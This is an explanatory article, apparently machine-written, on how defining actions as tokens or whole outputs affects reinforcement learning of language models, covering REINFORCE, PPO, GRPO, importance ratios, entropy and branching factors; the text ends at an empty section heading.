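# Exponentially large action spaces in reinforcement learning of language models, and their effect on training stability

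## What counts as an action when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pretraining, the much larger first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Reinforcement learning of language models came into use at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human judgements of its answers, and developers now use it to make models better at mathematics, programming and using tools.

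Researchers who train a language model by reinforcement learning can define an action as a single word or an entire reply. The choice matters because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) attributes unstable training to this growth. Other researchers argue that the number of possible replies matters little because a pretrained model assigns almost all its probability to a few continuations.

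In an example adapted from *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a language model controls an agent in a simulated home. The input describes the room and sets a task, such as finding something to eat, and a good reply would be "walk to the kitchen". The model generates its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can use. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the next token is drawn at random according to those probabilities.

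A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here, the language model is the policy. An output is the model's complete reply to one input. A rollout is either one output sampled during training or a sequence of outputs and the simulated home's responses to them. The simulator translates an output such as "walk to the kitchen" into a command, carries it out and returns a reward, for instance 1 if the agent finds food and 0 if it does not.

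### Three choices of action

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states (the situations in which the system acts), its actions, its transitions (how an action leads to the next state) and its rewards. There are three common ways to define these for text.

| What counts as one action | State | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token (per-token action) | The input plus the tokens generated so far | The new token joins the text | Usually zero until the last token |
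| The complete output (whole-output action) | The input | None: the episode ends | One score for the output |
| The output of one turn | The input plus all earlier outputs and responses | The environment or user responds | After each turn, or only when the task ends |

When each token is an action, the transition is deterministic. Appending "kitchen" to "walk to the" always gives "walk to the kitchen", whereas a robot that pushes a door may find it locked. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy. Yang and colleagues point out that this sets text apart from most reinforcement learning problems.

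When the whole output counts as one action, there are no transitions between states. Each episode consists of one input, one action and one score. This setup is called a contextual bandit, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes standard training on human preferences this way.

Agents need more than one output to complete a task. After the model outputs "walk to the kitchen", the simulator describes the kitchen, and the model might continue with "open the fridge". A turn is one output together with the response to it. The same command can now lead to different next states, since the fridge may be full or empty. Treating each token as an action does not remove this uncertainty. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *SeeUPO* that per-token transitions are also no longer deterministic in multi-turn tasks, because text from the environment enters the state between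 outputs.

Under all three choices, the reward usually comes late. A program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on code only when the text is complete, so a partial response such as "walk to the" gets no reward. Most implementations don't discount the reward for delay, so it counts as much for "walk" as for "kitchen". The problem of working out how much each token or turn contributed to the reward is called credit assignment.

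The per-token and whole-output views describe the same probabilities. By the chain rule, the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the input and the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, x the input and y an output of l tokens. Suppose each word of the command is one token, and the model gives "walk" a probability of 0.6, then "to" 0.9, "the" 0.8 and "kitchen" 0.3. The probability of the whole command is the product of these, about 0.13.

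### From reward to update

The basic method for turning rewards into changes in the model is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model generates an output and receives a score. If the score beats a reference level, the update makes that output more likely; if the score falls short, the update makes it less likely. Recent work on language models has revived interest in the method, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version used there:

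∇J(θ) ≈ (R(x, y) − b(x)) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

J is the average reward, θ is the model's parameters, and ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. R is the reward for the output, and b is the reference level, or baseline. The sum is over the output's tokens.

The average reward is a sum over every output the model could generate, which is too many to list. REINFORCE avoids listing them by using the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of this sum then becomes an average over outputs drawn from the model, which a batch of samples can estimate. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the formula is the same whether the output counts as one action or as l actions that share one reward. The choice of action changes the update only when some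 other part of the algorithm depends on it.

Estimates from a handful of samples are noisy, and subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. If the agent finds food in nine rollouts out of ten, a reward of 1 provides little information. With a baseline of 0.9, a success counts as +0.1 and a failure as −0.9. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on which output the model generated. Probabilities always add up to one, so raising some must lower others, and the baseline's effects cancel. The simplest baseline is the average reward of the batch.

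Subtracting the baseline from the reward gives an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better an action did than expected in its situation. With one reward and one baseline per output, every token gets the same advantage, including tokens that made no difference. A critic, which is a second model that predicts future reward from a partial output, can give each token its own advantage. If it predicts 0.4 after "walk to the" and 0.9 once "kitchen" is added, then "kitchen" gets an advantage of about +0.5. This method depends on the critic's predictions being good. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) left critics out of *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable ones by a general method.

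### PPO, GRPO and the drift penalty

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, uses a critic and takes several update steps on each batch of rollouts, since generating text is slow. After the first step, the model differs from the version that produced the samples. Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current model and off-policy when they come from an older or altered version. PPO corrects for the difference with the importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. PPO computes this ratio for each token because the ratio for a whole long output can reach extreme values. It also clips the ratio, so that a token stops affecting the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction its advantage favours. The usual limit is 0.1 to 0.2 on either side of 1, according to Lambert's *Lecture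 3*, part of a course on the subject. If "kitchen" had a probability of 0.30 when the model generated it and has a positive advantage, a limit of 0.2 means that PPO stops pushing its probability up once it reaches 0.36.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, keeps the clipping but drops the critic. The model generates several outputs for the same input, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one command out of four finds food, the average is 0.25, the successful command gets an advantage of about +1.7, and the others get about −0.6 each. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. All tokens in an output share its advantage, but GRPO computes a separate importance ratio for each token.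 It therefore treats the whole output as the action when computing the advantage and each token as the action when computing the ratio. Zheng and colleagues write that this mismatch has raised concerns about both soundness and stability.

Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch, but the model can still drift slowly over thousands of steps because each new batch starts from the current model. Many set-ups therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and add a penalty for moving away from it. For each generated token, they subtract the token's log-probability under the copy from its log-probability under the current model. Averaged over samples, this difference estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A coefficient sets the weight of the penalty. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty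 from the reward, while GRPO implementations usually include it directly in the training objective. The penalty matters most when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, since the policy can learn to produce repetitive or degenerate text that such a model scores highly. There is less to exploit when a program checks the answer, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models switch the penalty off.

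### What unstable training looks like

Zheng and colleagues call training stable when the training reward and benchmark scores both improve steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. The most obvious sign of instability is a reward that collapses or swings. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of training models to reason more briefly, defines a run as collapsed when the average reasoning falls below a certain length (500 tokens on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. The length condition suits that study but would make no sense for four-word household commands, so different papers may mean different things by "collapse".

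A rising reward doesn't prove that training is going well either. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed runs on one or a few processors, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The fault was in the reward, so the run is not evidence about the size of the action space.

The gradient norm, which measures how large a change each batch implies, is another warning sign. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an InternLM model consistently collapsed under plain GRPO, even with extra data filtering and tuned settings, and that its gradient norm fluctuated widely late in training. Spikes alone are weaker evidence. In the search-agent runs in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), occasional spikes stayed within a factor of ten of the median, and the reward kept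 rising smoothly.

When a policy loses variety, its entropy falls. Entropy is high when probability is spread over many tokens and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. An agent with near-zero entropy writes "walk to the kitchen" every time, and GRPO has nothing to compare in a group of identical commands. The entropy of Verma's search agent collapsed at step 30, and Verma also lists runs in which entropy collapses and then explodes. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), runs with lower entropy throughout training end with lower performance. This correlation doesn't establish how much the loss of variety contributes to the poor result.

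Finally, the same recipe can give different results when only the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws in a run) changes. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO under three seeds and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4%. The study's own improvement on GRPO scored higher under all three seeds, but its gains of 2.3 to 4.4 points were no larger than the gap between the best and worst GRPO seeds. Changing the seed can also make a run collapse. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, the only setting that had remained stable collapsed midway when the researchers started it from a different initialization.

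Some of the variation between seeds is evaluation noise. Lambert cites repeated evaluations of finished models in which the standard deviation of scores was 0.16 to 1.48 points, depending on the benchmark. More testing reduces that noise but doesn't show how another training run would have turned out. Lambert advises developers to run several seeds on their best settings, partly so they can keep the strongest model. A published score may therefore come from the best of several runs. Comparing two methods with one run each provides little evidence about which is more stable.

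## How fast does the number of possible actions grow, and what changes when it is counted by tokens?

For a model with a vocabulary of |V| tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible outputs by |V|, so there are |V|^l possible outputs of l tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens, a four-token command such as "walk to the kitchen" is one of about 10^18 possible outputs of that length.

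The vocabulary size of 32,016 comes from the February 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, who trained CodeLlama-7B, a programming model from Meta, to write short machine-learning programs. They set the maximum length, l, to 256 tokens, which gives 32,016^256 possible outputs, or about 10^1153. Length affects this number much more than vocabulary size does. Doubling the vocabulary would add 77 digits, while doubling the length would add 1,153. Including shorter outputs changes the total by less than 1%.

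Wen and colleagues call the exponent l the "context length", a term that usually covers the prompt as well as the output. The exponent should be the number of generated tokens, because the model doesn't choose its prompt. A 1,000-token description of the room, for example, adds nothing to the number of possible replies. Wen and colleagues' companion paper of May 2024 uses the number of tokens in the action as the exponent, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the maximum length of the generated text.

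The count includes every string of tokens, however meaningless, and takes no account of how likely a pretrained model is to generate each one.

### Large vocabularies and large numbers of outputs

Researchers have blamed unstable training on both the vocabulary size, |V|, and the number of possible outputs of length l, |V|^l, sometimes in similar words. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) hypothesised that the size of the action space is "a core cause of instability". They defined an action as one token, so the sizes they gave were vocabulary sizes, about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and 32,000 for Google's T5. Most reinforcement learning algorithms for discrete choices can comfortably handle only orders of magnitude fewer options. Their remedy was a mask that removes unlikely tokens at each step. However,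 their abstract attributes the instability to a "combinatorial action space", which fits the number of whole outputs better than the size of a vocabulary.

Wen and colleagues argued that optimising an entire output makes training unstable and slow to converge because it means exploring |V|^l possible outputs. Their method, ETPO, updates each token separately.

These hypotheses differ in what they imply about longer outputs. Suppose a developer keeps the vocabulary fixed and lets outputs grow from 4 tokens to 256. The model still chooses among 32,016 tokens at each step, so vocabulary size gives no reason to expect more instability. But the number of possible outputs rises from about 10^18 to 10^1153. If training did become less stable, that would count against vocabulary size as the only cause. It wouldn't show that the number of outputs was responsible, because longer outputs cause other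 difficulties too.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the vocabulary or the output length in their experiments. For the claim about instability, they cited the 2023 paper on Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes itself advice after each attempt. Reflexion never updates the model's parameters, so it can't show that a large action space destabilises parameter updates.

Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) already treated each token as an action, yet they still considered instability serious enough to need a new algorithm. This suggests that per-token actions are not enough to prevent instability.

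### From |V|^l to |V| × l

According to Wen and colleagues, treating each token as an action, instead of the whole output, reduces the action space from |V|^l to |V| × l, where |V| is the vocabulary size and l is the output length in tokens. In their setting, the token-level count is 32,016 × 256, or about 8.2 million.

This count is correct for the options along one output, which has 32,016 candidate tokens at each of 256 positions. It is also a fair measure of the computation ETPO needs to average the predicted reward over what the model might do next. Averaging over complete outputs would take about 10^1153 terms, whereas averaging over the next token takes 32,016 terms at each position.

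But a model may have to learn more than 8.2 million separate facts, because the value of a token depends on the tokens before it. "Kitchen" is a good fourth word after "walk to the" and a bad one after "burn down the". A table with one entry for each token at each position would have to give "kitchen" the same value in both commands. To distinguish the commands, a learner must treat each prefix (the tokens generated so far) as a separate state. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) defines the state space this way, as the set of all token sequences up to the maximum length.

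For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and outputs four tokens long, there are 3^4 = 81 possible outputs, while the "linear" count is 3 × 4 = 12. The model may have to choose its next token after any of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 prefixes, including the empty one. A table with a value for each possible next token after each prefix therefore needs 40 × 3 = 120 values.

| What is being counted | 3 tokens, length 4 | 32,016 tokens, length 256 |
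|---|---|---|
| Whole outputs | 81 | about 2.4 × 10^1153 |
| Tokens at each position, ignoring the prefix | 12 | about 8.2 million |
| Prefixes at which the model must choose | 40 | about 7.4 × 10^1148 |
| Pairs of a prefix and a next token | 120 | about 2.4 × 10^1153 |

Treating tokens as actions moves the exponential growth from the actions to the states, which are the prefixes. With a vocabulary of three tokens and outputs four tokens long, a learner that stored every value separately would need 120 entries for prefix-token pairs, but only 81 for whole outputs. In general, the number of prefix-token pairs is |V| + |V|² + … + |V|^l, which is larger than |V|^l for any output longer than one token.

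This trade-off was familiar in reinforcement learning before anyone applied it to language models. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes splitting a joint decision into parts, which simplifies the set of actions but makes the states more complex. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small example in which an agent that must pick one of four actions instead makes two binary choices. The agent then has three states to handle instead of one, because each possible first choice leads to a new state.

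The extra states don't always make the problem harder. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* points out that an algorithm can ignore the other states if it plans only from its current one. Similarly, a language model passes through only 256 prefixes to generate 256 tokens. Training is harder because the model must also choose well after prefixes that didn't appear in training.

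### When the saving is real

The smaller count therefore describes a real saving only if learning carries over from one prefix to another. In language models it often does, because the same parameters produce the probabilities after every prefix. An update that favours "kitchen" after "walk to the" will probably also favour it after "go to the". This generalisation doesn't come from treating each token as an action, since the model has the same parameters and generates text in the same way when the whole output counts as the action.

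Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that working token by token can save an exponential amount of computation if the best policy follows a formula with one set of parameters per position, shared by all prefixes of that length. The computation their algorithm needs depends on the ratio between a single token's probability under the best policy and its probability under the starting model. Suppose the best policy always generates one particular output of 256 tokens, and the starting model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half. The ratio is 2 for each token but 2^256, about 10^77, for the whole output. They regard the theorem as a proof of concept. They also note that generating text is statistically equivalent to a one-step problem, because the learner already knows what each token does to the text.

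More detailed feedback can also reduce the number of attempts needed. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that tries outputs until it has identified the best one. If it receives only one score per output, their bound is |V|^l attempts, even though it builds every output from tokens. If each token has its own score, the learner can reject a bad beginning together with all its continuations, and the bound becomes the smaller of |V|^(ξ+1) and |V|^l. Here ξ is defined so that the model providing the scores gives at least one output a probability of |V|^(−ξ) or more, so a smaller ξ means that the model favours some output more strongly. In the case with three tokens and four positions, if that probability is at least one third, then ξ is 1 and the bound falls from 81 attempts to 9.

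Both learners in this comparison choose from the same tree of tokens, so the saving comes from the additional scores, which Zhong and colleagues assume to be exact. When a program checks only the final answer, training doesn't have these additional scores unless a critic or another model estimates them.

### Why the basic update is the same

On-policy REINFORCE makes the same update whether the action is a token or the whole output, if every token receives the full reward. With per-token actions, the algorithm multiplies each token's gradient by the total reward after that token, minus the baseline. A single undiscounted reward at the end makes this multiplier the same for every token, and the tokens' gradients add up to the gradient for the whole output. The two updates are therefore equal for every sampled output, not just on average.

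In the "walk to the kitchen" example, the tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If the agent finds food, the reward is 1, and with a baseline of 0.25, each token's advantage is 0.75. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before it produces probabilities. Yao and colleagues derive that, if each logit can move freely, an update changes a sampled token's logit in proportion to its advantage times one minus its probability. This product is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 for "kitchen" and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 for "walk".

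We can also treat the command as a single action with a probability of about 0.13. The logarithm of that probability is log 0.6 + log 0.9 + log 0.8 + log 0.3, and only the last term depends on the logit of "kitchen". The result is again 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525.

Neither calculation contains the number of possible outputs. Relabelling tokens as actions can't make this algorithm more stable, because it leaves every update unchanged. A similar equivalence holds over several turns. *ArCHer* (2024) constructs a per-token version of a multi-turn task in which any policy that writes one token at a time has the same expected return as in the original.

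### Where the choice of action matters

The definition of an action can still affect training through credit assignment, importance ratios, clipping, discounting and length normalisation.

A critic can replace the shared reward with a separate advantage for each token. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use the fact that exact per-token advantages give the same average update as the full reward. Better credit assignment can therefore reduce noise without changing the average update. If the critic's predictions are wrong, the average update can change too.

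Suppose a model generated the command "walk to the kitchen" and has since halved its probability of starting with "walk", from 0.6 to 0.3, while its probabilities for the later tokens stayed the same. The importance ratio for the whole output is 0.5, and it applies to every token. With per-token ratios, "walk" gets 0.5 but "kitchen" gets 1, even though the current model would reach the prefix "walk to the" only half as often.

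Han and Hu show that whole-output ratios give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true average reward, while per-token ratios give an unbiased estimate for a substitute objective. In that objective, the current model chooses the tokens, but the older model still determines which prefixes occur.

Zheng and colleagues justify the substitute as a first-order approximation. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ for some small δ, the product of the ratios is roughly one plus the sum of the δs. This works when the two models are close, but small differences add up. If all 256 tokens have a ratio of 1.01, the approximation gives 3.56, while the true product is 12.8. The approximation leaves out interactions between tokens, which *VESPO* (2026) gives as a reason to keep the whole product.

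Another option, between using a single token and the whole output, is to multiply the ratios only up to the current token, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) does. In the household example, this gives "kitchen" the correct ratio of 0.5. A change in the probability of "kitchen" would not affect the ratio for "walk", which comes earlier. The paper proves that this version has lower variance than the full product.

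With the same 256 token ratios of 1.01 and a clipping limit of 0.2, PPO would clip none of the tokens. An algorithm that applied the limit to the whole-output ratio of 12.8 would clip all of them if the output's advantage was positive.

Clipping also interferes with the baseline, whose effects normally cancel on average. Han and Hu prove that clipped per-token ratios generally leave a bias even when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. They correct this bias by also subtracting the average clipped update over the vocabulary at each prefix. This takes 32,016 terms per token, or about 8.2 million for an output of 256 tokens, so |V| × l is the right count for this purpose. With whole-output ratios, the corresponding average would cover all |V|^l outputs, but it isn't needed because subtracting the group's average reward already has the same effect.

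If a per-token algorithm discounts future reward by 1% per token, the first token of a 256-token output receives less than 8% of the final reward, while the last token receives all of it. A whole-output algorithm doesn't have this gap. Wen and colleagues show that discounting within an output changes the problem the model is solving, and that this change grows with the number of tokens and disappears when the discount factor is 1. They therefore discount between turns but not between the tokens of one turn. Lambert expects discounting to become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls and other steps are distinct decisions.

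In the February 2024 paper, Wen and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama-7B by comparing the best programs found with and without a 1% discount between tokens. They used a measure of classifier quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average over 14 datasets was 0.8015 with the discount and 0.8090 without it, and leaving it out was at least as good on every dataset. But the average gap was smaller than the typical variation between splits of the data, so the derivation is stronger evidence than the experiment.

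The version of the GRPO objective that Yao and colleagues analyse normalises for length by dividing each output's contribution by its number of tokens. For the same advantage and importance ratio, a token in a 4-token output then has 100 times the weight of one in a 400-token output. Plain REINFORCE does not divide by length, whichever definition of an action it uses.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), introduced in 2025, instead normalises the importance ratio by length, taking the l-th root of the ratio for a whole output of l tokens. For the 256-token output, this turns 12.8 back into 1.01. The normalised ratio stays manageable, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* notes that it no longer fully corrects for the difference between the two models. A four-token output with per-token ratios of 1.01 would get the same normalised value, although its true ratio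 is only 1.04.

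## How much of that space does a pretrained model use?

The count |V|^l includes every string of tokens, but a pretrained model gives almost all of them a probability close to zero. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that the size of the action space is therefore a minor concern in practice. Earlier studies had found that REINFORCE gives noisy updates and fails when there are as many actions as in text, but Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those studies trained models from a random or weak starting point. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), only a few tokens have a substantial probability at each step, so they expect destructively large updates to be rare.

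They checked this on a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. After the first token, the model gave about 60% of the probability to its top token and over 90% to its top 16, which are 0.05% of the vocabulary. The model was less certain about the first token, and its uncertainty fell most right after it. The household agent's commands follow a similar pattern. Many words could start a command, but once the model has written "walk", the next token is almost certainly "to".

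These measurements support the argument when replies are short and in a familiar style. The model had already learned from the same kind of conversation used for reinforcement learning, and its replies after reinforcement learning averaged between 17 and 104 tokens, depending on the method. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so even slight uncertainty at each step builds up over a much longer reply.

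### The effective number of outputs

The entropy at one position is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the model starts a command with "walk" 60% of the time and "go" 40% of the time, the entropy is 0.67 nats. Entropy ranges from zero, when the model is certain of the token, to 10.4 nats, when all 32,016 tokens are equally likely.

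The exponential of the entropy is an effective number of options, meaning the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. For the choice between "walk" and "go" it is 1.96, so a 60:40 split is almost as open as a coin toss. Entropies of successive tokens add up, when averaged over the prefixes that the model generates. The effective number of outputs is therefore

N = exp(l × h)

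where l is the length in tokens and h is the average entropy per token. With an illustrative 0.3 nats per token, each token multiplies the effective number by 1.35, and 256 tokens give exp(76.8), or about 2 × 10^33.

The raw count for the same length was about 10^1153, so concentration removes more than 1,100 digits. But 2 × 10^33 is still far more outputs than any training run could sample. Pretraining reduces the base from 32,016 to 1.35, but the count still grows exponentially with length. At 0.3 nats per token, an output of about 8,900 tokens has as many effective alternatives as the raw count for 256 tokens. Reasoning models do write outputs that long. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one 32-billion-parameter model averaged about 12,200 tokens per answer on AIME problems.

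*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured exp(h) directly and called it the branching factor. The table shows some of its measurements and what each would imply for 256-token outputs if the branching factor stayed constant.

| Model and task | Branching factor | Effective outputs of 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (a reasoning model), science questions | 1.23 | about 10^23 |
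| Llama-3.1-8B (pretrained only), science questions | 1.35 | about 2 × 10^33 |
| A model fine-tuned on examples and then on preferences, story writing | 2.17 | about 10^86 |
| The same model after fine-tuning on examples only, story writing | 2.35 | about 10^95 |
| The same model before any fine-tuning, story writing | 4.05 | about 3 × 10^155 |

The branching factor depends heavily on the task, although the science questions also used a lower sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Fine-tuning typically reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold across tasks, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. The branching factor also tends to fall as a model generates more text, so extrapolating from a short output overestimates the number of long ones.

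But the measurements can also understate how much of the space a model uses during reinforcement learning. Yang, Li and Holtzman sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, whereas reinforcement learning often samples from the full distribution, which has a higher entropy.

### Which tokens are real decisions?

The average of 0.3 nats mostly reflects a few open choices among many near-certain tokens, rather than slight uncertainty everywhere. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answer AIME problems and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which means one token had more than 99.8% of the probability. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, roughly that of the choice between "walk" and "go".

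The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new reasoning step. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions "forks". *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) likewise finds high entropy at about a quarter of the tokens in training rollouts. At the remaining positions, successful and failed outputs had nearly identical entropy distributions.

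Wang and colleagues then tested whether a model can learn from the forks alone. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. One version of each model learned from every token, while the other discarded the gradients of all but the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per question.

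| Starting model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME problems, where the 32B model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy substantially lowered its performance.

Later studies have not consistently reproduced the gains. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared the two approaches in 12 combinations of subject, model size and algorithm, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Training on the top 20% scored higher in six comparisons and lower in six, with differences from −3.0 to +1.1 points. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found small losses at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and a gain of 0.8 points at 7 billion. Both studies used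 one fixed seed, so differences this small could be noise. Neither tested a 14B or 32B model, where Wang and colleagues had found a clear advantage. The safer conclusion is that training can ignore most of a model's tokens with little loss in performance.

Discarding near-certain tokens changes little, partly because they already contribute very little to the update. For the same advantage, a sampled token's logit changes in proportion to one minus its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.999 gets 1/400 of the change that a token with a probability of 0.6 gets. Lv, Zhang and Zhang prove that as a token's probability approaches one, its entropy and the size of its gradient shrink at nearly the same rate.

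Lv, Zhang and Zhang also trained a 1.5B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, and its average accuracy still rose from 13.0% to 35.8%. Training on all tokens raised it to 41.1%. Part of the gain from low-entropy tokens may come from learning the expected answer format, but the result doesn't fit the claim that forks account for nearly all of the improvement.

### How much does reinforcement learning change?

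Another way to find the important decisions is to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions of it, one from DAPO and the other from SimpleRL, a recipe that keeps the model closer to its starting point. At each position in a trained model's answers, they measured how far its next-token probabilities were from the base model's. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed the probabilities at a much larger share of positions, so not all further training produces sparse changes.

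They then swapped tokens between the models. The base model wrote an answer, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models differed strongly. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model chose the tokens at those positions. The counts below exclude swaps in which both models would have chosen the same token. The accuracies are for AIME 2024.

| Main writer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without and with swaps |
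|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

A few dozen or a few hundred tokens thus account for nearly all of the difference in accuracy. The base model also already ranked most of the new choices highly. Where the models differed strongly, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

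Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found even sparser changes in four smaller pairs of models. Reinforcement learning changed the most likely token at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and the new token was nearly always in the base model's top five. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at each disagreement reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was close to guaranteed, because both models always picked their most likely token, so the replacements recreate the trained model's answer. The control is more informative, because random substitutes from the base model's top 20 did no better than leaving the base model alone, which shows that the improvement depends on which tokens are substituted.

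In both studies, the trained model supplied the right tokens, so the experiments show that a small number of changes is enough, but not that those changes are easy to find. If each of the 38 swaps in the SimpleRL experiment were a choice between two tokens, there would be 2^38 combinations, or about 270 billion. For the 280 DAPO swaps, there would be about 10^84. But Meng and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily as they allowed more swaps, with no sharp threshold, so a partly correct set of choices already helps and a model doesn't have to find one exact combination.

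### Equally good outputs

The effective number of outputs also includes outputs that differ only in ways that don't affect the reward. "Walk to the kitchen", "go to the kitchen" and "head for the kitchen" are three outputs, but a simulator that can parse all three returns the same reward for each.

Suppose an output contains ten choices between two equally likely tokens, and everything else is certain. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible outputs. If each choice is between synonyms, all 1,024 outputs succeed. If one option at each choice is a mistake that ruins the answer, only one output in 1,024 succeeds. The two cases have the same entropy and effective number of outputs, but they differ in the share of the model's probability that lies on successful outputs. As a result, the first task needs no learning, while the second rarely gives a reward.

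Training with a right-or-wrong reward also increases this share. Akgül and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Davis and Recht that popular algorithms for such rewards all perform gradient ascent on some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. The total number of strings doesn't appear in that objective.

For the same reason, high entropy is an imperfect sign of a real decision. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model splitting its probability between "company" and "company's", which an entropy threshold would count as a fork. The paper instead substitutes alternative tokens, generates several continuations from each and checks whether the outcomes differ. This test is more direct but needs many extra rollouts.

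Two phrasings may look equivalent to a person even though a model continues better from one than the other. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, many of the base model's tokens were reasonable substitutes for the trained model's, and some were practically synonyms, but the base model's tokens still led to different continuations and lower accuracy.

### Where concentration may fail

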